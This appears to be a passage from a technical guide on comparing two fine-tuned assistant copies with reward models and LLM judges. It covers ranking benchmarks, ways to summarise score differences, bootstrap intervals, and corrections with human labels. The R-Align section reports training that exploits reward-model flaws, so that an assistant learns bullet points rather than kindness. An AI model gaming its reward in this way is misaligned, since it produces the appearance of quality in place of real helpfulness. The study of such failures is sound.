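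Gera and colleagues also compared their results with accuracy on RewardBench for the ten evaluators that appear in both, and found that evaluators that were better at judging single pairs did not always rank assistants better. This may be partly because the LLM judges used somewhat different prompts in the two tests, and because makers of reward models may have tuned them to RewardBench.

The main limit of *JuStRank* for copies A and B is that its systems range widely, from Gemma 2B, a very small model, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most pairs are easy to order, so an evaluator can reach a high tau while doing little better than guessing on close pairs. The evaluators also scored responses to Arena Hard prompts, while the human votes came from different prompts, which Arena Hard was designed to resemble.

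### When the assistants are close

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested how well LLM judges, not trained reward models, order systems with similar Chatbot Arena ratings. They had the judges rank 18 systems, then recalculated Kendall's tau on only the pairs whose ratings differed by less than a threshold, which they lowered step by step. They excluded pairs that human voters had not clearly separated, so every remaining pair had a correct order.

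Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by 0.25, from roughly 0.75 to 0.5, when the ratings differed by at most about 40 points, a gap that corresponds to a human win rate of about 56%. The share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings therefore fell from roughly seven in eight to three in four.

Gao and colleagues name checkpoints fine-tuned from the same model as a common case of close systems, but they did not test any. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that differed only in the reward model that had chosen the training replies, and let Chatbot Arena's users vote on them. The best copy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap of 44 points. Nearly all the other gaps between the nine were smaller than 40. Copies A and B may well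 be as close, and Gao and colleagues' judges began to fail at gaps of this size.

However, the biases that *JuStRank* measured may not fully apply to two assistants trained from the same base model. The two probably share many habits, and a bias that raises both scores equally doesn't change their ranking. The evaluator's reaction to habits that the two sets of dialogues taught differently can still affect the ranking, and none of these studies measured that reaction for trained reward models.

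The prompts also affect how well an evaluator ranks assistants. Gao and colleagues had 12 judges choose between pairs of replies, and all 12 agreed better with Chatbot Arena on Arena Hard's prompts than on AlpacaEval's easier ones. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.49 on AlpacaEval and 0.84 on Arena Hard. Two competent replies to an easy prompt probably differ little except in style.

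Gao and colleagues also tested whether the judges that are most accurate on pairs are the best at ranking systems. Their test was cleaner than *JuStRank*'s because it made both measurements on a single dataset of human choices, with the same prompts, replies and systems. Ordering the judges by accuracy on pairs gave a substantially different result from ordering them by how well they ranked the systems that wrote the replies.

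### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues trained their nine assistants to find out which properties of a reward model predict how well it works for training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human choices between replies from 20 chatbots. Each reply is labelled with the chatbot that wrote it, so the benchmark can measure both how often a reward model agrees with the human choice and how well it ranks the 20 chatbots. A separate part uses questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following. On these, the best reward model picked a correct reply over an incorrect one 69% of the time.

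For the training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the replies, and the researchers paired its top-scoring reply to each prompt with a randomly drawn one. They trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the chosen replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They then collected 12,190 votes in Chatbot Arena. The table shows these results alongside the reward models' performance on the benchmark's hard prompts.

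| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Rank correlation over 20 chatbots | Arena score of the assistant it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
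| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| Naive verbosity baseline | 59.8% | 0.34 | not trained |

Skywork-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on pairs of the nine reward models but ranked the chatbots best. The assistant trained with it did no better than the original Llama model, which scored 1178. OffsetBias was the worst at ranking, but the assistant trained with it was one of the better ones. The verbosity baseline, which judges replies by their length, was more accurate on pairs than Skywork-Gemma but nearly useless for ranking. This fits the arithmetic above, since the errors caused by preferring longer replies consistently favour the same wordy chatbots.

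In Frick and colleagues' analysis, a reward model's accuracy on human choices best predicted the trained assistant's score (a correlation of about 0.71 in the table), while its rank correlation had almost no relation to the score (about −0.05). Using a reward model's weakest categories of prompt instead of its average improved the prediction further, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results among these nine reward models. The experiment covers a single base model and training method, and the lower five of the nine scores are hard to tell apart from the untrained model's, given margins of about ten points.

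*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the online summary by Frick, Li and colleagues of their work, concludes that accuracy may be suitable for choosing a reward model for training, and rank correlation for choosing one for evaluation. The middle column is therefore the relevant one for copies A and B. But it still describes 20 assorted chatbots, so it has the same weakness as *JuStRank* when the assistants are close.

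### RewardBench 2 and the current leaders

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited successor to RewardBench. For most of its prompts, a reward model must give its top score to the one good reply among four, so guessing yields 25%. The benchmark does not measure how well a reward model ranks assistants or agrees with human taste. Its 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users, fall into six categories: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring "red" to "green". Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

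Malik and colleagues tested how well these benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance in two uses, one of which is best-of-n selection. For that test, one model wrote 16 replies to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, and each of 113 reward models selected the reply it scored highest. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected replies.

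The correlation is this strong partly because the reward models vary widely in quality. The paper lists results for 17, including three very poor ones deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation is about 0.92 across all 17, but falls to about 0.66 without those three. The benchmark is a sound way to avoid bad reward models for filtering dialogues, but is less reliable for choosing among good ones.

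For reinforcement learning, the researchers used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly published assistant that averaged 54.1 on their tests before this training. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all produced assistants that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The three with the highest benchmark scores, 69 to 73, produced assistants that averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. These three were built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to the mismatch with the assistant. (Such kinship can also distort an evaluation, because reward models slightly favour the replies of the model they were built on.)

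Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the paper's table with 84.1%. Two versions of LMUnit, an evaluator built on a general language model, follow with 82.1% and 80.5%, then Databricks' PGRM with 80.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as an LLM judge, scored 79.5%. Even the leader scored only 66% on precise instructions. This ranking dates from 2025 and newer models have probably changed it, so the developer should check the live leaderboard before choosing.

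A place near the top is a reason to shortlist a reward model, but it doesn't show that the model can rank assistants. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the best reward model in *JuStRank*, scored 73.9% here, ten points behind the leader. The Skywork V2 models came out after both *JuStRank* and Frick and colleagues' study, so neither tested them as rankers.

### Right choices for wrong reasons

Even for training, a reward model's accuracy may not reveal a serious fault. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing between two replies. They resemble LLM judges, though developers often train them for the task. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks, including a pairwise version of RewardBench 2. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3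 model by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the assistant improved on outside tests when trained with Qwen3-14B, and its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the reasoning behind the models' choices. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but its reasoning credits the reply's bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations for the correct choices and check whether each reward model's reasoning matched. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had mismatched reasoning, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. An assistant trained on such a reward can learn to use bullet points without learning to be kind.

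The researchers then correlated benchmark results with the average performance of the trained assistants. Plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which requires both the right choice and a matching reason, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

These figures make accuracy look weaker than it generally is. They appear to rest on seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large influence. Among the other six, whose results the paper lists, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates at about 0.81 with the assistants' performance, and the stricter score at about 0.90. The safer conclusion is that accuracy did not identify the one reward model that failed badly. An ordinary reward model gives no written reasons that a developer could check, but it too can prefer the right reply because of its layout. The developer can test for this by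 removing the formatting from good replies and checking whether their scores fall.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also raises a theoretical objection to using accuracy as a guide to training, which is that accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, whereas different errors affect training differently. Comparing two finished assistants involves no training, so this matters less there than whether the errors favour A or B.

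### Checking the scores against people's ratings

No benchmark covers the developer's own assistants, so the developer can only test the reward model on their replies. Meta's Llama 2 team did a version of this in 2023, collecting test prompts for helpfulness and safety and asking three annotators to rate each reply on a seven-point scale. The average reward score rose with the human rating, which the team took as support for using the scores to measure single replies, even though the reward models had learned from comparisons between pairs of replies.

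The team then used reward scores to choose among candidate versions at each round of training, which was cheaper and faster than human evaluation, and confirmed the major versions with human raters. They worried that their own reward models would drift away from human preferences as the assistants trained against them, so they also scored the assistants with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. They saw no divergence.

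This kind of check can look better than it should, because a good correlation over all replies can hide poor choices within each prompt. In this invented example, people rate two replies to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Human ratings of the two replies | Reward scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 and 8 | 8 and 9 |
| Medium | 6 and 5 | 5 and 6 |
| Hard | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |

The correlation across the six replies is 0.92, yet the reward model scores the worse reply higher on every prompt. The correlation is high only because the scores track which prompts are easy to answer well. Conversely, a reward model that orders every pair correctly can have a low overall correlation if its offsets vary enough between prompts. A check of whether a reward model can compare A and B should therefore use the score differences between replies to the same prompt.

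The most direct check is to have people choose between A's and B's replies on a sample of the test prompts and count the reward model's errors in each direction. This gives estimates of $a$ and $b$, which no public benchmark can provide for these two assistants. The sample has to be fairly large: with 300 labelled prompts and the error rates of 14% and 6% used earlier, the estimate of $a-b$ would be 8 points with a standard error of about 3.4. That is enough to detect a strong bias towards one assistant, but not a slight one. The developer can also use the same labels to correct the reward model's result.

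## Turning scores into a comparison and correcting it with human labels

After the reward model scores both copies' replies to the same prompts, the developer has one score difference per prompt and must combine these into a single verdict. The method of combining them can determine which copy wins. A sample of human labels can then correct the result, although the reward model's scores save less human work than one would expect from how many there are.

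### Three summaries that can disagree

Let $d_i$ be the score of A's reply to prompt $i$ minus the score of B's reply, over $m$ prompts. The usual summaries are the mean difference, the win rate and the average Bradley–Terry probability:

$$\bar d=\frac1m\sum_i d_i,\qquad \text{win rate}=\frac1m\sum_i \mathbf 1[d_i>0],\qquad \bar P=\frac1m\sum_i\sigma(d_i).$$

Suppose the differences on five prompts are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and −3.0. A wins four of the five, a win rate of 80%, but the mean difference is −0.32, which favours B. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the differences into probabilities that people prefer A's reply: 0.60, 0.57, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.05. These average about 0.48, close to a tie.

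The win rate depends only on the sign of each score difference, so the reward model can exaggerate or understate the differences as long as it ranks the two replies to each prompt correctly. But a lead of 0.2 counts as much as a lead of 3.0. The win rate is the right summary when the developer wants to know how often A's reply is better and trusts the reward model's rankings more than the size of its score differences.

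Comparing assistants by mean difference assumes that score gaps are comparable across prompts, so that a deficit of 3.0 on one prompt outweighs leads of 0.2 to 0.5 on four others. Training gives little support for this assumption when gaps are large. The training loss is 0.05 when the annotator's choice leads by 3.0 and 0.002 when it leads by 6.0, so the training data barely determine which of the two gaps the network outputs. The mean is still the right summary if rare, very bad replies matter more than frequent small advantages, provided that someone reads the replies behind the largest gaps. If A's fifth reply would wipe the user's disk and B's is sound, the mean reflects the size of that gap, while the win rate counts it as one loss like any other.

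The average probability estimates the share of human choices that would go to A, which is usually what the developer wants to know. It limits the influence of any one prompt, but it assumes that the reward model is calibrated, meaning that people choose A's reply in 60% of the pairs with a predicted probability of 60%. The table shows how the summaries change if the last difference is larger, or if another reward model gives the same order but doubles every difference.

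| Summary | Original scores | −3.0 becomes −6.0 | All differences doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean difference | −0.32 | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Average probability | 47.9% | 47.0% | 53.4% |

Doubling the score differences changes the average probability from favoring B to favoring A. Since many evaluators exaggerate the gaps between assistants, the developer should check the scale of the differences before using this average. To correct the scale, the developer can fit a logistic regression of some human choices on the score differences, which gives a factor $c$, and replace $\sigma(d_i)$ with $\sigma(c\,d_i)$.

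To test how well evaluators rank whole assistants, Gera and colleagues aggregated scores using means, medians, win rates and a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Among the ten best evaluators, all three reward models did best with plain means, while three of the seven LLM judges did best with win rates. The researchers picked each evaluator's best method after seeing the results, so this doesn't settle which method to use, but it suggests that the mean's sensitivity to extreme scores does limited harm over 500 prompts. A developer who gets different winners from different methods should report the disagreement and read the prompts that caused it.

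Win rates also need a rule for ties. Reward models rarely produce ties because they output decimals, but LLM judges that grade each reply separately often do. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade replies to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs. If A wins 60% of the remaining third, its win rate is 60% when the developer drops the ties and 53% when each tie counts as half a win. Asking the judge to compare two replies directly cut ties from 60% to 4% on a separate set of 7,000 pairs.

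### Pairing the scores and resampling the prompts

The test prompts are a sample of what users might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. The developer should estimate this sampling error from the differences $d_i$, not from two separate averages. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt m$. If a prompt raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, that shift cancels in $d_i$ and doesn't affect the standard error.

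In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and differences between replies to the same prompt accounted for 26%. Pairing removes the variance between prompts, which cuts the standard error roughly in half, as much as using nearly four times as many prompts would. The gain may well be larger for a reward model, because its arbitrary offset for each prompt adds to the variance between prompts. Developers lose this advantage when they put an error bar on each copy's average and check whether the two bars overlap.

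The bootstrap gives an interval for any of the summaries. The developer draws $m$ prompts at random from the $m$ test prompts, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each prompt keeps both of its scores. The developer recomputes the summary, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With the five prompts above, B's lead depends on the single prompt with −3.0, because the mean difference is positive in the about 33% of resamples that miss that prompt and negative in all the others.

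The units being resampled have to be independent. If each copy wrote four replies to every prompt, or held five-turn conversations, all the scores for one prompt or conversation must stay together. Treating the turns as separate prompts would make the interval too narrow.

Comparing two closely matched assistants takes many prompts. When the win rate is near 50%, its standard error over $m$ prompts is about $0.5/\sqrt m$, which is 2.2 percentage points for 500 prompts and 1.1 for 2,000. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 2,400 prompts.

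### Errors that more prompts don't reduce

A bootstrap interval describes what the reward model would prefer on other prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't account for the reward model's errors. For example, the earlier evaluator errs more often against A, so it gives A a win rate of 47.6% when people prefer A on 52% of prompts. With 500 prompts, the typical 95% interval runs from 43% to 52% and just reaches the true value. With 10,000 prompts, it runs from 46.6% to 48.6%, and the developer would wrongly conclude with confidence that B is better.

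Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, found a similar effect in simulations with several judges of unequal quality. When they pooled the judges as if all were equally reliable, the intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the number of comparisons grew. Their remedy is to give judge $k$ its own slope $\gamma_k$ in the Bradley–Terry model,

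$$P(i \succ j \mid \text{judge } k)=\sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the quality of assistant $i$. A judge that chooses almost at random gets a slope near zero and hardly affects the ranking. The same model could combine several reward models. But the slope measures how sharply a judge follows the ranking that the judges jointly support, so a bias that they all share survives.

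Variation between training runs is a separate problem. If the developer trains $k$ copies on each dataset and scores vary between runs with standard deviation $s$, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$ from this variation alone, however many prompts are used. In Gaddipati and colleagues' study, $s$ was about 0.2 and the gap was 0.13. This standard error was about 0.16 with the three runs they used per dataset, and would have been about 0.28 with one. A bootstrap over prompts that compares one copy from each dataset leaves out this error completely.

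### Correcting the win rate

Human labels can correct the evaluator's bias. The developer takes a random sample of the test prompts and has people choose between A's and B's replies, shown in random order. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023 with a close forerunner from 2018, combines these labels with the much larger set of automatic scores.

For each pair of replies, let $h=1$ if the person prefers A's reply and 0 otherwise, and let $g=1$ if the evaluator prefers A's reply. There are $n$ labelled pairs, which the evaluator has also scored, and $N$ further pairs with scores only. The plain correction is

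$$\hat\theta_{\text{plain}}=\bar g_N+\big(\bar h_n-\bar g_n\big),$$

where the bars are averages over the labelled or unlabelled pairs. The bracket measures how far the evaluator's win rate is from the human one on the labelled pairs, and the formula applies the same shift to the large set.

Suppose people label 200 pairs and prefer A in 54% of them. On those pairs the evaluator prefers A in 61%, and it agrees with the human choice in 70%. On 2,000 further pairs it prefers A in 62%. The corrected win rate is

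$$0.62+(0.54-0.61)=0.55.$$

Its standard error combines two variances. The evaluator's win rate on the 2,000 pairs has a variance of $0.62\times0.38/2000=0.00012$. The shift depends on $h-g$, which is 1 or −1 on the 30% of pairs where person and evaluator disagree and 0 elsewhere, with a mean of −0.07. The variance of $h-g$ is $0.30-0.07^2=0.295$, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00148 for the shift. The total is 0.00159, so the standard error is 4.0 percentage points.

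The 200 human labels alone give 54% with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.54\times0.46/200}$, or 3.5 points. Adding 2,000 automatic scores made the estimate less precise because $h-g$ varies more from pair to pair than $h$, which has a variance of 0.248. With the same seven-point bias, the evaluator would have to agree with people on about 77% of pairs for the plain correction to be more precise than the labels alone.

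Few evaluators agree with people that often on open-ended chat. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge agreed with 68.34% of human choices between chatbot replies. This was slightly higher than the best reward model's agreement with people on the hard prompts in Frick and colleagues' benchmark.

### Giving the scores less weight

The remedy is to let the scores move the human estimate only part of the way:

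$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar h_n+\lambda\,(\bar g_N-\bar g_n).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the human win rate, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the plain correction. Any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate, because the two averages in the bracket estimate the same quantity. The developer can therefore choose the value that minimises the variance. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give it as

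$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,g)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(g)}.$$

The totals and the 70% agreement determine how the 200 labelled pairs divide:

| | Evaluator prefers A | Evaluator prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 85 | 23 | 108 |
| People prefer B | 37 | 55 | 92 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The covariance is the share of pairs on which both prefer A, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated: $85/200-0.54\times0.61=0.0956$. The variance of $g$ is $0.61\times0.39=0.2379$. The best weight is then

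$$\lambda^*=\frac{0.0956}{1.1\times0.2379}\approx0.37,$$

and the estimate is $0.54+0.37\times(0.62-0.61)=0.544$, or 54.4%. Its variance is the variance of the human estimate minus a saving:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{n}-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,g)^2}{n(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(g)}=0.00124-0.00017=0.00107.$$

The standard error is 3.3 points. Getting that precision from human labels alone would take about 233 pairs, so the 2,000 automatic scores add about as much precision as 33 more human labels.

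The evaluator's uncorrected 62% has a 95% interval from 60% to 64%, which would make A the clear winner, but the corrected interval runs from 48% to 61% and includes 50%. If A's true share is 54.4%, then with human labels alone the developer would need about 490 for an even chance of an interval that excludes 50%. Adding the evaluator's scores on an unlimited number of pairs would reduce that to about 415.

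Estimating $\lambda$ from the same labels introduces a small bias, which should matter little with 200 labels. It matters more that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the test pairs, as the correction assumes. If the developer labels only the pairs with the closest scores, the correction will fit those pairs and may be wrong for the rest.

With a reward model, the developer can also set $g$ to the predicted probability $\sigma(d_i)$ instead of reducing each pair to a win or a loss. The formula still works, and the human labels correct any miscalibration in the average. A gap of 0.1 then counts for less than a gap of 3.0, which usually makes $g$ track the human choices more closely. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fits a flexible curve from the evaluator's score to the human label. In the paper's simulations, this gave the narrowest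 intervals when the relationship was not a straight line.

### Correcting through the error rates

Another correction takes the earlier formula for the measured win rate, $W=p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b$, with $a$ and $b$ the evaluator's error rates where people prefer A and B, and solves it for the human win rate $p$:

$$\hat p=\frac{W-b}{1-a-b}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. In the worked case, $a=23/108=21\%$ and $b=37/92=40\%$, so $\hat p=(0.62-0.402)/0.385=56.6\%$. Its standard error is about 8.6 points, about what the developer would get from 33 human labels alone. The two error rates are uncertain because each comes from only about 100 labelled pairs. The small denominator also magnifies errors, multiplying an error in $W$ by 2.6, one in $a$ by about 1.5 and one in $b$ by about 1.1.

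Chen and colleagues proved that, with win-or-loss verdicts and large samples, the plain correction has a variance no larger than the Rogan–Gladen estimator's, and the version with the best weight has a variance no larger than the plain correction's. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as LLM judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, the methods used 10% of the human labels. In three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the 90% intervals around the uncorrected win rate never contained the true value. The weighted correction's intervals contained it in close to the intended 90% of splits for all six combinations, and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. Even the weighted intervals were about as wide as the 40 to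 50 human labels would give alone, so the judges saved little human labeling.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it can reuse old labels. If the labelled pairs come from an earlier comparison in which A's rival was much weaker, their human win rate is too high for the present comparison, and the estimate from prediction-powered inference will also be too high. The Rogan–Gladen estimator takes only the error rates $a$ and $b$ from the old sample, so it stays accurate if these are the same in both comparisons.

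A judge's error rates often differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when one set of error rates is used for both models in a comparison. LLM judges marked answers to exam questions as right or wrong, so the true accuracy was known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's. Its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen estimator with shared error rates made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. Prediction-powered inference with labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and the interval also missed the true value.

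The same danger applies to copies A and B. If the developer later trains a copy C on a third dataset and reuses the error rates from the comparison of A and B, a change of five points in $b$ would turn an even match into an estimate of 56.5%. Each copy learns its own habits from its training dialogues, and the evaluator's error rates may depend on those habits. Collecting new human labels for each pair of copies is safer, and with those labels the weighted correction is the better method.

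### How many labels an evaluator can save

The 2,000 scores in the worked case were worth only 33 labels, and 2 million would not have been worth many more. Dorner and colleagues proved a general limit for win-or-loss verdicts. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human choices. No unbiased method that labels pairs at random can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

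$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

however many pairs the evaluator scores. In the worked case, $\rho^2=0.0956^2/(0.2484\times0.2379)=0.155$, so the factor is at most 1.18 and 200 labels can be worth at most about 237. The remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled pairs, where the developer has to learn how the evaluator errs.

For two evenly matched assistants and an evaluator that errs equally often in both directions, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The limit then depends on agreement alone:

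| Agreement with people | $\rho^2$ | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.78 |

The paper's best-known result concerns assistants that are better than their judge. Let $b^*$ be the true score, such as the share of questions an assistant answers correctly or the share of comparisons it wins. If the evaluator's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than $b^*$, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the evaluator can at best double the value of the human labels. The condition is stricter than it may look. An evaluator that always declared the assistant right would provide no information, yet it would agree with the truth a share $b^*$ of the time, at least as often as any evaluator the theorem covers.

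An evaluator that makes mistakes can still be useful. Suppose people prefer an assistant's reply to a rival's on 90% of prompts. The evaluator picks the rival on every prompt where people do, but also wrongly picks it on another 10% of prompts. It therefore agrees with people on 90% of prompts, which equals the assistant's true score. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, close to the limit of 2.

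The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the worked case, because agreement of 70% is higher than A's true score of about 54%. It also won't apply to most comparisons between copies trained from one base model, since their win rates are near 50%. Only the general limit applies in these cases, but an evaluator would still need about 85% agreement to double the value of the labels in an even match.

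Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for LLM judges on two tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it exceeded two only when the strongest judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compared the replies of six models and GPT-4 was the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped on MMLU, but the factor stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better. The proof does not depend on how the evaluator works, so it also holds for the verdicts of a trained reward model.

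Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when an LLM judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise result than the human labels alone. None of seven judges met it on Chatbot Arena data, though strong judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the task is easier. When the two assistants are evenly matched and the judge's two error rates are equal, the condition requires about 85% agreement with the human labels. At that level, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is only as precise as the labels alone, while the weighted correction would already be as precise as having twice as many labels.

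The developer could use some labels to improve the evaluator and try to raise $\rho$. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang et al., 2025) uses fewer than 100 human ratings to select and weight a mixture of existing metrics, including reward models, and newly written LLM-judge criteria. This helped a good deal on unusual tasks such as judging product descriptions, but hardly at all on the helpfulness of chat replies, where the mixture's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34, against 0.33 for prompting the same language model as a judge. An evaluator also looks more accurate than it is on the labels used to fit it, so the developer needs a separate set for the correction.

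### Reporting the result

Under Fiedler's checklist for judge-based results, researchers state whether the figure is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether those labels were for outputs from the models being compared. They also report the evaluator's error rates and an interval, and name the sources of randomness the interval covers. Most of the checklist applies unchanged to reward models.

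In the worked case, the developer would report that the evaluator preferred A on 62% of 2,000 prompts. They would also report that correcting this figure with human labels for 200 randomly chosen pairs from the same source lowers the estimate to 54.4%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 61%. The evaluator erred on 21% of the labelled pairs where people preferred A and on 40% of those where they preferred B. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of prompts and labels, but not from retraining. On this evidence, A is probably slightly better, though B could be the better one.

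If the developer can collect 200 more labels, it may be better to use them on another pair of training runs. Suppose the true win rate varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Combined with the 3.3-point standard error from the labels, this gives a total standard error of 4.4 points. Doubling the labels on the existing copies lowers the total to about 3.8, whereas training a second A and a second B and labelling 200 of their pairs lowers it to about 3.1.

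## Checking whether the evaluator is related to the source of the dialogues

Suppose GPT-4o wrote copy A's training dialogues and Gemini wrote copy B's. If GPT-4o then judges the two copies, or a reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices scores them, A may be rated higher just because it writes like GPT-4o. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. Preference leakage is an inflated score caused by the evaluator being related to the model that generated the assistant's training data. Human labels can correct for it, but the developer can learn much about the risk before paying for any.

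### How a generator's habits reach the evaluator

Language models have writing habits, such as how often they use bullet points or how they begin an answer. Fine-tuning makes the training replies more probable token by token, so the assistant picks up these habits along with the substance. Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model on answers from three different generators, then trained a small text classifier to tell the copies' replies apart. The classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

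An evaluator related to the model that wrote the dialogues may already favour that model's habits. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges from four model families compare replies from those families, excluding each judge's own replies. Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other families' text. They also favoured their own family's replies, and adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced this preference by 61%. This is consistent with judges rewarding familiar text but doesn't prove it, because text that is more predictable to a judge could also be better by that judge's standards.

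A judge can have this bias without being able to identify the text it favours. When Li and colleagues tested whether judges could identify replies from models trained on the judges' own outputs, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, close to chance.

### The lineage audit

The developer can check whether such a link is possible by tracing where the dialogues and the evaluator came from. For a reward model, this means identifying the source of the dialogues, the sources of the replies and labels used to train the reward model, and its base model.

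The model that wrote the assistant's turns is the most important source to record for the dialogues, because assistants trained on the dialogues learn to reproduce those turns. The developer should also record any model whose outputs were used to train that model, since habits can carry over through more than one round of such training.

The source of the replies in the preference data and the source of the labels can each influence a reward model. If one model's replies usually beat weaker ones in the training pairs, the reward model may learn to treat that model's style as a sign of quality. If a language model chose the winners, training pushes the reward model to reproduce that model's preferences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) note in *One Bias After Another* that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are heavily represented in widely used open preference datasets.

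The base model matters because preference training doesn't erase everything the model learned earlier. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

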